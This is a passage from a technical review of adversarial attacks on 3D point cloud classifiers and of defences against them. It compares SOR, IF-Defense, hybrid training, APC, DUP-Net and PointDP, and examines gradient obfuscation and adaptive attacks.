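Against shifting and adding, the results depended on the network. On PointNet, KNN-Defense raised accuracy from 0% to about 90% against both the original shifting attack and the adding attacks of Xiang and colleagues. On PointNet++, its accuracy against the targeted version of AOF was 39.8%, compared with 69.5% for IF-Defense. Jamali and colleagues tested only PCT on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. There, KNN-Defense did slightly better than the other defences against removal, but against points added under the Hausdorff distance it reached 44.1%, compared with 55.9% for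 SOR.

Jamali and colleagues do not describe an attack that accounts for the neighbour search. An attacker who knows the defence could try to move a cloud's features towards training objects of the wrong class, instead of stopping as soon as the ordinary classifier makes a mistake. The researchers also chose k by comparing results under various attacks, which may have favoured their method in the final tests.

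### Pretrained and multimodal models

A vision-language model learns to give a picture and its caption similar feature vectors. Versions for 3D data add an encoder for point clouds, so the features of a scanned chair resemble those of the word "chair". The model can then classify a cloud by comparing its features with those of each class name. Because such models learn from far more data than ModelNet40 contains, they might be harder to fool.

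The results in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, by Gu, Lu and colleagues, don't support this hope. Their pretrained model classified 71.0% of ModelNet40 objects correctly without an attack. Under white-box attacks, its accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04% in five of eight cases, including both attacks that add points. Removing 200 points lowered it only to 53.0%.

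Gu and colleagues then tried to make the model more robust by training only its prompts, which are short lists of adjustable vectors that the model processes along with its normal input. They used ten vectors for the point cloud encoder and three for the text encoder, and kept both encoders fixed.

MRPD trains prompts that make a smaller model's features resemble those of three "teacher" networks. The teachers are an image encoder that receives depth pictures of the cloud, a stronger point cloud model and a text encoder. The image encoder should help because changes designed to fool a 3D network often lose their effect in a flat picture. For each object, training makes the model's features more similar to the teacher's features for that object than to those for other objects. It skips an object if the correct label isn't among the teacher's top choices. MRPD needs no attacked clouds in training,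 and the defender can discard the teachers afterwards.

The table compares MRPD with adversarial training on ModelNet40.

| Attack | Adversarial training, white-box | MRPD, white-box | Adversarial training, transfer | MRPD, transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting, L₂ | 68.2% | 80.8% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| Shifting, AOF | 54.7% | 54.9% | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| Shifting, AdvPC | 32.6% | 40.0% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
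| Adding, Chamfer | 68.6% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 73.1% |
| Adding, Hausdorff | 56.8% | 68.3% | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing 200 points | 72.5% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 65.9% | 72.6% | 62.4% | 65.7% |

MRPD's average accuracies are far above the pretrained model's 21.1% under white-box attacks, but robustness explains only part of this gain. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 71.0% to 90.5%, probably because the pretrained model had never been adapted to ModelNet40. Gu and colleagues tested SOR, DUP-Net and IF-Defense on that unadapted model, which put those defences at a disadvantage. Comparing MRPD with a model whose prompts were trained only for ordinary classification would show how much the teachers contribute to robustness.

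Adversarial training is the fairer comparison because it reached 90.0% without an attack, but the version tested may have been weak. The paper lists 40,960 additional parameters for it on ModelNet40 and 15,360 on ScanObjectNN, which is 1,024 per class in both cases. That suggests Gu and colleagues trained only a new last layer and left the vulnerable features unchanged. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD's lead under white-box attacks shrank to 3.2 percentage points, and adversarial training did better against point removal.

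The white-box accuracies also look too high. On ModelNet40, six of the eight attacks fooled MRPD more often when the attackers computed them on another model. An attacker with full access to MRPD could reuse those point clouds, so a well-designed white-box attack should fool it at least as often. Either the attacks had different budgets or the white-box versions failed to find the model's weaknesses. If we take the lower of the two accuracies for each attack, MRPD averages 65.0% and adversarial training 60.9%, which reduces MRPD's lead from 6.7 to about 4 percentage points.

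## Why defences built for one kind of attack fail against the others

Huang and colleagues argue that existing defences generalise poorly to attacks unlike those they were designed to counter. This is hard to check by comparing papers, because most teams test a defence with their own attacks, budgets and networks. When two papers disagree, either the kind of attack or the set-up could be the reason. Two studies each ran about a dozen attacks against several defences in a single set-up. Ji and colleagues used transfer attacks on ModelNet40, and *APC* reports white-box attacks on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. Their results largely support the claim, but the failures don't always follow the division into adding, shifting and removing points.

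### Eleven attacks on eight networks

Ji and colleagues computed 11 attacks on one PointNet and tested the resulting clouds on eight other networks: a second PointNet with different training settings, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointConv, PCT, CurveNet, and the newer RPC and GDANet. One attack added 100 points, one removed 200 points by saliency score, and nine shifted points by at most 0.16 per coordinate.

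Average accuracy was 67.06% without a defence, 75.19% with statistical outlier removal (SOR), 78.4% with IF-Defense and 79.35% with hybrid training. Combining all three methods raised it to 83.45%. These averages include accuracy on unattacked clouds as a twelfth score, alongside the 11 attacks. Without that score, they are 0.4 to 2 percentage points lower, but their order is the same.

Some of the attacks were too weak to test the defences properly. 3D-Adv, for example, transfers so poorly that the undefended networks still averaged 87.8% accuracy under it, compared with 89.1% on unattacked clouds. A defence can recover little accuracy in such a case, but it can still damage the cloud. Ji and colleagues give this as one reason why SOR sometimes did worse than no defence.

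Removal attacks do harm the networks, and SOR makes the harm worse, lowering accuracy on all eight networks by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 59.64% to 57.86% on PointNet and from 73.10% to 66.94% on DGCNN. IF-Defense, which rebuilds the surface after running SOR, raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average and lowered it on DGCNN and PointConv.

### Hybrid training

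In hybrid training, which Ji and colleagues proposed, the defender chooses k attacks, splits the training objects of each class into k equal parts, and applies a different attack to each part. The attacked clouds then join the training data with their correct labels. (Wu and colleagues had used the same name for training on a mixture of clean and restored clouds, which involves no attacked clouds.)

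The recipe trained the classifier on three attacks, all with larger budgets than in the tests. One added 200 points, another removed 300 points by saliency score, and the third used PGD to shift each coordinate by up to 0.20.

Hybrid training protected PointNet well against the attacks used in training, raising accuracy from 34.32% to 80.15% under PGD and from 59.64% to 77.55% under removal. It was much less effective against two unseen attacks. Under KNN, accuracy was 64.71%, compared with 80.06% for SOR. Under L3A, a shifting attack whose search is designed to avoid getting stuck in poor solutions, accuracy was 50.28%, only 5 percentage points better than with no defence and 13 points worse than with SOR. KNN and L3A both shift points, as PGD does, so training on one shifting attack didn't protect PointNet well against the other two.

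### Errors in the benchmark's tables

The paper's summary table lists 76.26% for hybrid training on PointNet under SI, the attack that moves points along the surface, but its full results list 53.08%. The combined defence scored 76.26% in the full results, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong row. Ji and colleagues describe hybrid training as strong against SI, which fits only the higher figure. If 53.08% is correct, hybrid training handles SI badly, as it does KNN and L3A.

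The hybrid training results for four of the eight networks, PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet, have a larger problem. Their accuracies under KNN and AdvPC all match those of IF-Defense to two decimal places, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Their PGD results look wrong too. Hybrid training reached 77% to 81% under PGD on the other four networks but only 39% to 54% on these, although PGD was one of its training attacks. These rows may contain IF-Defense results from another run.

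The next table therefore averages only PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv. One figure in it is less certain, because the full results list the same accuracy, 72.12%, for PointConv with SOR on unattacked clouds and under removal. The unattacked figure is more likely to be the mistake, since the other networks with SOR scored 87% or more on unattacked clouds.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | IF-Defense | Hybrid training | Combined |
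| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 100 points | 78.2% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| Removing 200 points | 70.2% | 65.8% | 70.9% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| Shifting, PGD | 19.7% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Shifting, SI | 31.2% | 68.2% | 74.3% | 54.4% | 79.3% |
| Shifting, L3A | 48.8% | 69.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 76.6% |
| Shifting, KNN | 60.3% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Shifting, AOF | 57.2% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 75.8% | 82.9% |
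| All 11 attacks | 62.2% | 72.7% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 83.2% |

Hybrid training and IF-Defense have almost the same overall average, but hybrid training is far better against PGD and removal, while IF-Defense is far better against SI, L3A and KNN. Combining them helps because they fail against different attacks. The combined defence runs SOR, rebuilds the cloud with the same surface network as IF-Defense, and passes the result to a classifier with hybrid training.

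The combination does worse than hybrid training alone against PGD and point removal, probably because cleaning changes clouds that the classifier had already learned to handle. Ji and colleagues tested the parts in pairs against AOF, GeoA3 and SI. SOR with hybrid training did almost as well as all three parts together, and SOR with rebuilding did worst.

### APC: a correction for every point

APC, short for adversarial point counterattack, tries to combine the strengths of cleaning and training. It is a small network that sits in front of the classifier and moves each point of the incoming cloud by a learned amount. After SOR has deleted isolated points, it works in four steps:

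1. For each remaining point, it computes local features from the point and its nearest neighbours.
2. Max pooling over all points gives one global feature vector that describes the whole object.
3. From the local and global features together, a further network computes three numbers for each point, its correction.
4. APC adds the corrections to the coordinates and passes the cloud to the classifier.

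APC trains on pairs of clouds, each consisting of an original x and its attacked version. If x̃ is the corrected cloud, the training minimises

J + α·D_C(x, x̃) + β·(mean squared difference between the features of x and x̃)

J is the classification loss. D_C is the one-sided Chamfer distance from the corrected cloud to the original. The last term compares the features that the classifier computes from the two clouds. Both weights were 5 for PointNet on ModelNet40. The classifier doesn't change during this training. Correcting a cloud takes 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense in the same test.

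The design suits shifted points better than removed ones. APC returns exactly as many points as it receives, so if an attacker removes 200 of 1,024, no more than 824 reach the classifier. APC can move some of these into the hole, but this thins out the rest of the surface. The Chamfer term doesn't reward the move, because the distance is already zero when every remaining point is an original one. Only the classification loss and the feature comparison can reward filling the hole.

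### Training on one attack or three

*APC* first tests versions of its defence that were each trained on a single attack. On ModelNet40, they averaged 86.2% accuracy against the attack they were trained on, close to PointNet's 87.6% on unattacked clouds. Against the other attacks, they averaged only 74.8%.

Training on more attacks improved accuracy even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. PointNet's average accuracy over 11 attacks was 75.5% with one training attack, 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three. The improvement was much smaller on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, from 73.5% to 74.5% and then 76.1%.

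The full version of APC for ModelNet40 was trained on KNN, HiT and the removal of 200 points by saliency. The table below shows PointNet's accuracy with this version and with other defences. "PGD training" is adversarial training on PGD, and hybrid training used the same three attacks as APC. An asterisk marks an attack that the defence was trained on.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | IF-Defense | PGD training | Hybrid training | APC |
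| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 100 points | 0.0% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| Adding three clusters | 0.2% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Shifting, PGD | 11.7% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 85.8%* | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Shifting, SI | 0.0% | 72.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Shifting, KNN | 4.7% | 65.3% | 80.4% | 68.4% | 79.6%* | 84.0%* |
| Shifting, HiT | 0.9% | 16.7% | 83.6% | 51.6% | 62.5%* | 85.9%* |
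| Removing 200 points | 36.1% | 38.6% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 75.5%* | 79.4%* |
| All 11 attacks | 6.0% | 65.8% | 80.6% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

PGD training gave the most uneven protection of the three training methods. PointNet reached 85.8% under PGD attacks, but 68.4% under KNN, 59.1% under removal and 51.6% under HiT.

These accuracies would probably be lower against an attacker who accounted for the defence. The attackers had full access to the classifier, but *APC* and its supplement report no attack computed through the correction network. The attacks on the retrained networks may not have accounted for the retraining either. 3D-Adv has no fixed limit on how far it moves points, so an attacker who computed it on a retrained PointNet could keep moving them until the label changed. But PointNet with PGD training kept 86.0% accuracy under 3D-Adv, which suggests that the attacked clouds were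 made for the original PointNet.

Not every attack worked on every network. Adding 100 points lowered PointNet's accuracy to 0.0%, but lowered undefended PointNet++ only from 89.1% to 84.4%. The 87.6% accuracy with APC in that test is therefore weak evidence that APC protects PointNet++ against added points.

### Delete, restore or move back

These failures may occur because the kinds of attack need opposite repairs. A defender should delete added points but replace removed ones, so a method that always does one of these will be wrong for the other kind of attack.

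The benchmark by Ji and colleagues fits this explanation. On the four networks with reliable results, SOR raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points under attacks that add points and lowered it by 4.4 under attacks that remove them. The results in *APC* fit it less well. SOR raised accuracy under removal by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points on all three networks, both on ModelNet40 and on each of the three variants of ScanObjectNN.

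The results may differ because these removals targeted the network under test, and deleting more points may have disrupted the attacker's careful selection. In the benchmark, the attacker had chosen the points for another network. But Zhou and colleagues also used a white-box attack on PointNet and found that SOR lowered its accuracy, so implementation details may matter more. Either way, SOR helped little against removal, raising accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, compared with more than 80 for PointNet when points were added.

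Restoring the surface addresses what SOR can't, but it depends on a good guess about the original object. IF-Defense raised PointNet's accuracy under removal from 36.1% to 58.3% on ModelNet40. On ScanObjectNN, however, PointNet's average accuracy under attack was only 42.2% with IF-Defense, compared with 69.4% with SOR. The defence caused most of that damage, since it cut PointNet's accuracy on unattacked scans from 80.4% to 43.3%, and the attacks made little further difference. A surface network trained on clean, complete shapes apparently turns many partial scans into something PointNet can't recognise.

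Defending against shifts often requires moving points back. SOR protects PointNet well against shifts that leave isolated points, but HiT spreads each shift smoothly over nearby points, so SOR finds few outliers and accuracy stays at 16.7%. A method that moves points can also fail if it was trained on only one type of shift. *APC* tests PD-LTS, a network designed to remove ordinary measurement noise. With it, PointNet reached 83.9% accuracy under PGD but only 8.5% under HiT and 7.3% under KNN. Under removal, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.1% without a defence.

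A similar conflict arises inside the classifier. Alonso and colleagues argue that a robust network should respond weakly to changes along an object's surface and strongly to changes off it. This makes sense when a change off the surface means that the object has a different shape, but a stray added point also lies off the surface, and the defender wants the network to ignore it. The principle therefore does not by itself protect against attacks that add points, which fits the uneven results of their defence, MAPR, against such attacks.

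### How much information removal destroys

No repair can restore information that the attack has destroyed. If this loss caused most of the errors in point-removal attacks, every defence would fail on roughly the same point clouds.

The benchmark allows a partial test, because all eight networks received the same attacked clouds. After hybrid training, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv each correctly classified about 86% of the clouds that were missing 200 points, only 3 to 4 percentage points below their accuracy on complete clouds. PointNet classified 77.55% correctly, a drop of 11 percentage points. So most of the clouds seem to have kept enough information to identify the object, and most of the errors made by the undefended networks, whose error rate averaged 70.2%, were avoidable.

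This conclusion has a weakness because the saliency score depends on the correct label, so the attack removes different parts from a lamp than it would if the same object were labelled "vase". A network trained on such clouds could learn to infer the label from where points are missing. Testing it against another removal method, such as the one-by-one search of Wicker and Kwiatkowska, would show whether it had learned to recognise incomplete objects in general. Lost information should also matter more when the attacker removes more points or the scan was already incomplete.

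### Budgets without a common unit

Training against several kinds of attack requires a budget for each. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, states the ideal version of such training. Adapted to point clouds, the defender would solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over k of (max over x' in Δₖ(x) of J(θ, x', y))]

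Here k stands for adding, shifting or removing, and Δₖ(x) contains every cloud an attacker can make from x within the budget for k. For each object, the defender runs every attack and trains on the result with the highest loss.

Distance and number of points have no common unit, so the defender has to set a separate limit for each. If the limit on shifting is loose and the limit on removal is strict, shifting will nearly always give the highest loss, and the network will learn little about missing points. The method also has to run a full attack of each kind on every object. Ji and colleagues' method needs less computation because it runs only one attack on each object, but that attack may not be the most harmful one for that object.

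Results also depend on the attack's budget, which limits how far it can move points. Under the PGD attack, PointNet with SOR keeps 42.1% accuracy in the benchmark and 84.4% in *APC*. Ji and colleagues allowed shifts of 0.16 per coordinate, so a point could move by up to 0.28. *APC* used a budget of 0.5 without naming the measure. If that budget limits the L2 norm of the shift across the whole cloud, an even shift would move each of the 1,024 points by only about 0.016, less than a tenth of the maximum Ji and colleagues allowed.

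An average over attacks has a similar weakness because it depends on how many attacks of each kind it includes. Nine of the benchmark's 11 attacks shift points, so removal counts for one eleventh of the result. If adding, shifting and removing each counted for a third, hybrid training's lead over IF-Defense on the four reliable networks would grow from 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, and SOR's gain over no defence would shrink from 10.5 to 5.8. Alonso and colleagues' headline gain for MAPR, 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN, is also an average, and on ModelNet40 it includes a slight loss under removal.

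An attacker who can choose the attack succeeds on any object that at least one attack works on, so accuracy can't be higher than it is under the most effective single attack. On the four networks, that gives upper limits of 24.2% for SOR, 38.1% for IF-Defense, 54.4% for hybrid training and 72.8% for the combined defence. The true figures are probably lower, since different attacks may succeed on different objects.

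### Attacks outside the training set

Even with well-chosen budgets, the defender can train only on the clouds that particular attacks find. A budget of 0.20 per coordinate allows PGD to reach many of the clouds that SI, L3A and KNN would produce, but it may never find them.

The benchmark supports this explanation. On the four reliable networks, hybrid training raised accuracy by 60 percentage points under PGD, but by only 23 under SI, 15 under KNN and 8 under L3A. Part of the difference arises because PGD had done more damage, which left more accuracy to recover. Comparing hybrid training with SOR avoids this problem. SOR, which involves no training, beat hybrid training by 9 to 14 percentage points under SI, KNN and L3A.

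Training a model against another kind of attack can also weaken its defence against the kinds already covered. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that image classifiers trained on several types of change were less robust to each type than classifiers trained on that type alone.

The ScanObjectNN results in *APC* show something similar. Its hybrid training used 3D-Adv, PGD and removal. On scans of objects alone, hybrid training did 2 to 8 percentage points better than PGD training against point removal, depending on the network, but 6 to 11 percentage points worse against added clusters. Its average over all seven attacks was lower on PointNet and PointNet++ and about the same on DGCNN. Neither method trained on added clusters, so training on missing points may have made the networks more vulnerable to extra ones. The smaller share of PGD examples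 in the mixture could also explain the worse results against clusters.

Training on an attack doesn't guarantee protection against it either. In the ModelNet40 tests, DGCNN with hybrid training reached only 52.1% accuracy under the KNN attack, one of the three attacks it was trained on. PGD training did about as well, at 51.9%.

### When protection carries over

A defence works most reliably across attacks that leave similar traces. A point far from the surface looks the same whether an attacker added it or shifted it there, so SOR can delete it in either case. This is why SOR protects PointNet against both 3D-Adv, which shifts points, and added points.

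Learned defences can benefit in the same way. APC was not trained on any adding attack, yet PointNet with APC reached 86.4% accuracy with 100 added points and 86.3% with added clusters. SOR accounts for much of this, since it reached 80.9% and 84.3% alone. But without SOR, APC still averaged 83.9% over all 11 attacks, which would require an average of about 70% on the two adding attacks even if the other nine had not lowered accuracy at all. The correction network had learned to pull stray points towards the surface, and this works for added points too.

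PointNet averaged 85.3% over the eight attacks that APC hadn't trained on and 83.1% over the three it had. The three training attacks are harder, so the difference doesn't mean that unfamiliar attacks are easier for APC. But the results show that training on a well-chosen mixture of attacks can cover a wide range of attacks that don't take the defence into account.

Training on other attacks helps least against removal. On ModelNet40, PGD training left PointNet 27 percentage points below its unattacked accuracy when 200 points were removed. Even APC, which had trained on removal, did worse under removal than under any other attack on all three networks. Including removal in the training mixture did help, as hybrid training beat PGD training under removal in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by 1.5 to 16.4 percentage points.

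APC's corrections can also protect a network they weren't trained with. Corrections trained with PointNet gave PointNet++ an average of 83.1% and DGCNN 81.5% on ModelNet40, only about 2 percentage points less than corrections trained with each of those networks. Corrections trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN protected PointNet less well. It averaged 77.2%, below IF-Defense's 80.6%, although *APC* claims to outperform the earlier defences consistently in this test.

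## Attackers who know the defence

DUP-Net removes outliers from a point cloud and then adds points. When Zhou and colleagues tested it against a shifting attack computed for PointNet alone, DUP-Net kept PointNet's accuracy at 84.5%. Later attacks computed for DUP-Net and PointNet together reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can score well because it makes the correct label harder to change, or only because it stops the attacker's gradient from pointing towards a wrong label. In the second case, which researchers call gradient obfuscation, point clouds that fool the system still exist, and an attacker who searches differently can find them.

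Attacks on the undefended model can't distinguish between these two explanations, because they don't search for point clouds that fool the model and its defence together. Even an attack on the whole system may fail only because it lacks a reliable gradient. A yes-or-no decision such as the one in SOR has no useful gradient, and a random step such as SRS gives a different gradient on every run.

When a step in a defence has no useful gradient, evaluators use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for images in 2018. The evaluator runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if a similar, differentiable function had been used. For example, rounding turns 0.537 into 0.54 and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the evaluator computes the gradient as if the number had been left unrounded, which gives 1. This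 gradient is approximate, but the attacker only needs a direction that usually raises the loss, and can recompute it after every step.

If a defence includes random steps, the evaluator runs it many times on the same cloud and averages the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). When SRS deletes 500 of 1,024 points, a single run gives no gradient for almost half the points. *TARO* (2026), which tests a defence for images, averages over 15 runs. The chance that SRS deletes a particular point in all 15 runs is about 1 in 47,000.

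*DRIFT* (2025) reports that, on images, the two methods together reduced the accuracy of four classifiers to 0% when they were protected by JPEG compression, and to between 5% and 11% when they were protected by random image transformations.

As with MRPD, a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, or a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs, with the same budget. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading.

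### DUP-Net under an adaptive attack

*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* applies this approach to DUP-Net. PU-Net, the part that adds points, is an ordinary network, so gradients pass through it. To handle SOR, the attack runs it at each step, records the surviving points in a mask, and computes the gradient through PU-Net and PointNet for those points only. This gradient leaves out how shifting a point changes SOR's threshold, but the attack updates the mask as the points move.

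The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, depending on which part of the system the attacker took into account.

| Attack computed on | PointNet | PointNet with PU-Net | DUP-Net | Average L₂ distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet with PU-Net | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

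An attacker who accounted for PU-Net but not for SOR still failed on three quarters of the objects, so SOR was the main obstacle. It also made the successful shifts more than twice as long, but a distance of 1.62, spread evenly over 1,024 points, is only about 0.05 per point. The paper describes the altered clouds as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but its evidence is pictures, not a study with participants.

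PGD reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% with an even smaller limit of 0.01 per coordinate, which lets a point move by at most 0.017. The paper calls this attack "naïve" in one place and "adaptive" in another, so it's unclear whether the attack used the mask. The mask may have been unnecessary, because such small shifts leave few outliers for SOR to delete.

### GvG-PointNet++

GvG-PointNet++, which Dong and colleagues published in 2020, builds the defence into the network. PointNet++ computes features for local groups of points. The modified network also predicts a "gather vector" for each group, an arrow from the middle of the group to the centre of the whole object. If the arrow ends more than 0.08 from the object's actual centre, the network discards that group's features, on the assumption that a group with altered points will probably produce a wrong arrow.

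Dong and colleagues tested the network with a white-box attack that raised only the classification loss J. Whenever such an attack disturbs a group's arrow too much, the network discards the group, and its gradient disappears with it. The adaptive attack therefore maximises

J − β·G

where G is the total error of the arrows and β is a weight that the attacker finds by binary search. The attack changes the label while keeping the arrows accurate, so the altered features stay in use.

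A second adaptive attack only raises G, without using the label. It spoils so many arrows that the network discards most of its features and has too few left to classify the object. The next table shows the remaining accuracy.

| What the attack maximises | Limit of 0.01 per coordinate | Limit of 0.05 per coordinate | L₂ limit of 0.08 | L₂ limit of 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 15.4% |
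| J − β·G | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| G | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.7% |

According to the paper's summary, its adaptive attacks have a 100% success rate. Against GvG-PointNet++, they reached that rate only when the limit on changes to each coordinate was 0.05 or higher, but even the weakest adaptive attack left about a fifth of the objects correctly classified.

### Adversarial training with other kinds of pooling

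The same paper then examines adversarial training, which has no separate cleaning step for an attacker to get around. It tests whether max pooling limits what a network can learn from attacked clouds. The experiments use PointNet and two related designs, DeepSets and DSS, which also combine the features of all points in a single pooling step. The attacks use seven PGD steps in training and 200 in testing, and can change each coordinate by at most 0.05.

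| Pooling | PointNet, no attack | PointNet, PGD | DeepSets, PGD | DSS, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 23.9% |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Sorting (SoftPool) | 79.8% | 30.1% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| Sorting (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

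Median pooling did worst, even though a few extreme values barely change a median. The paper found that PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss of a network with median pooling, which in effect obscures the gradient PGD follows. Training with seven steps therefore produced weak adversarial examples, and the network had no protection against the stronger ones that 200 steps found.

Max pooling passes the gradient for each feature back to only one point, so the other 1,023 points in the cloud contribute nothing to training that feature. Summing uses every point, but it gives altered points the same weight as the rest and lowers accuracy on unattacked clouds. Attention learns a weight for each point, but the simple versions apply the same weight to all of a point's features, and their results were close to those of summing.

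Sorting-based pooling orders the values of each feature from highest to lowest and gives each rank a learned weight. In the earlier example, the first feature had the values 3, 2 and 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled value is 2.3. If an attacker raises the highest value from 3 to 6, the maximum rises by 3, but the weighted sum rises by only 1.5. Every point with a nonzero weight also receives a gradient, so training can use more of the cloud.

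DeepSym, the paper's own design, replaces the weighted sum with a five-layer network that all features share. Before sorting, it applies an extra linear layer, because the usual activation function sets about half the values to zero, which makes the order unstable. Classifying a cloud takes 3.1 milliseconds with DeepSym, compared with 2.2 with max pooling.

Training with 20 PGD steps instead of seven raised accuracy under attack from 33.6% to 47.0% with DeepSym, but only from 16.1% to 18.5% with max pooling. This fits the idea that max pooling limits how much the network can learn from harder examples.

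The exact figures are less certain. BIM, another attack that takes repeated gradient steps, left the seven-step DeepSym network at 52.5% accuracy, 19 percentage points higher than PGD did with the same budget and number of steps. The choice of attack therefore mattered about as much as the choice between DeepSym and max pooling.

### Hidden gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training can also hide gradients. *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) tested three adversarially trained networks with white-box and black-box attacks. (Jiachen Sun is also the first author of the 2020 paper.) The white-box attacks included AutoAttack, here a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The black-box attacks included SPSA, which nudges all the coordinates at random and estimates a gradient from the change in the output, and Nattack, which searches for a distribution of clouds that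 fool the model. Each coordinate could again move by at most 0.05.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| PGD, white-box | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack, white-box | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA, black-box | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack, black-box | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

On DGCNN and PCT, attackers who saw only the model's outputs did far better than attackers with full access, which is the warning sign described above. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the nearest-neighbour search in both models. A gradient can show how the features change if a point moves and keeps its neighbours, but not how they change if the move gives it different neighbours. PointNet has no neighbour search and doesn't show the effect.

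The neighbour search can't be the whole explanation, because PGD with the same limit fools an undefended DGCNN almost every time. Training on PGD examples may have made the gradients of DGCNN and PCT less useful to an attacker without making their predictions stable. White-box tests may therefore greatly overstate the robustness of adversarially trained versions of these two networks.

PointNet's 52.1% also makes the pooling study harder to interpret. In that study, an adversarially trained PointNet with the usual max pooling reached only 16.1% under PGD with the same limit. Its training rotated the clouds at random, which makes the task harder, and its accuracy without an attack was 7 percentage points lower. Such training details may matter more than the kind of pooling.

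### Diffusion purification

PointDP uses a diffusion model as a denoiser. It first adds random noise to the incoming cloud x:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is standard random noise, and a is close to 1 when the defence adds little noise. With a = 0.99, for example, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, twice the largest shift allowed in these tests. The noise masks the attacker's chosen shifts, and the denoiser then moves the points back towards the kind of shape it saw in training.

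Too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much erases the object, so PointDP uses 10 of the model's 200 noise steps. An encoder also computes a code from the incoming cloud, which gives the denoiser a description of the object. Across six networks, purification lowered accuracy on unattacked clouds by about 5 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks. One pushes the encoder's code away from that of the clean cloud, so the denoiser works from a false description. The other, which they call BPDA, approximates the gradient through the denoising steps by solving a second equation backwards. In a further test, they averaged gradients over the random noise.

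The table compares attacks on the classifier alone with results from the adaptive tests. The adaptive PGD figures are for BPDA.

| Attack | PointNet, classifier alone | PointNet, adaptive test | Six networks, classifier alone | Six networks, adaptive test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting, PGD | 78.1% | 77.1% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Shifting, AdvPC | 69.7% | 69.9% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Adding | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
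| Removing 200 points | 68.9% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.9% |

AdvPC and point removal both lowered PointNet's accuracy more than BPDA with PGD, which Sun and colleagues call the strongest adaptive attack. Nattack, a black-box attack, also did better than BPDA on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points, although they describe black-box attacks as much less effective. These gaps are uncertain because the adaptive tests used only 128 point clouds, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

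Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP still relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue that this can be a good defence "as long as the obfuscation is sophisticated enough", because the many random steps are hard for an attacker to model, but add that stronger attacks might break it.

Later work on images gives reason to take that possibility seriously. In the comparison in *TARO*, the image defence on which Sun and colleagues based PointDP kept only 51.25% accuracy under an EOT attack, while three adversarially trained classifiers kept about 65%. *Purify++* (2023) names the repeated passes through the diffusion model as a possible cause of obscured gradients. *DRIFT* left out the full-gradient attack on that image defence because the attack needed too much memory, so its tests do not show whether the defence would withstand it.

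The result for point clouds also depends on the attack's small budget. When Huang and colleagues tested PointDP as a baseline for 3D-ANC, PointNet's accuracy was 33.2% under IFGM and 23.5% under AdvPC. Their IFGM attack had a clip threshold of 0.5, ten times the limit in PointDP's own tests, and they ran PointDP with five noise steps instead of ten.

### Tests of current defences

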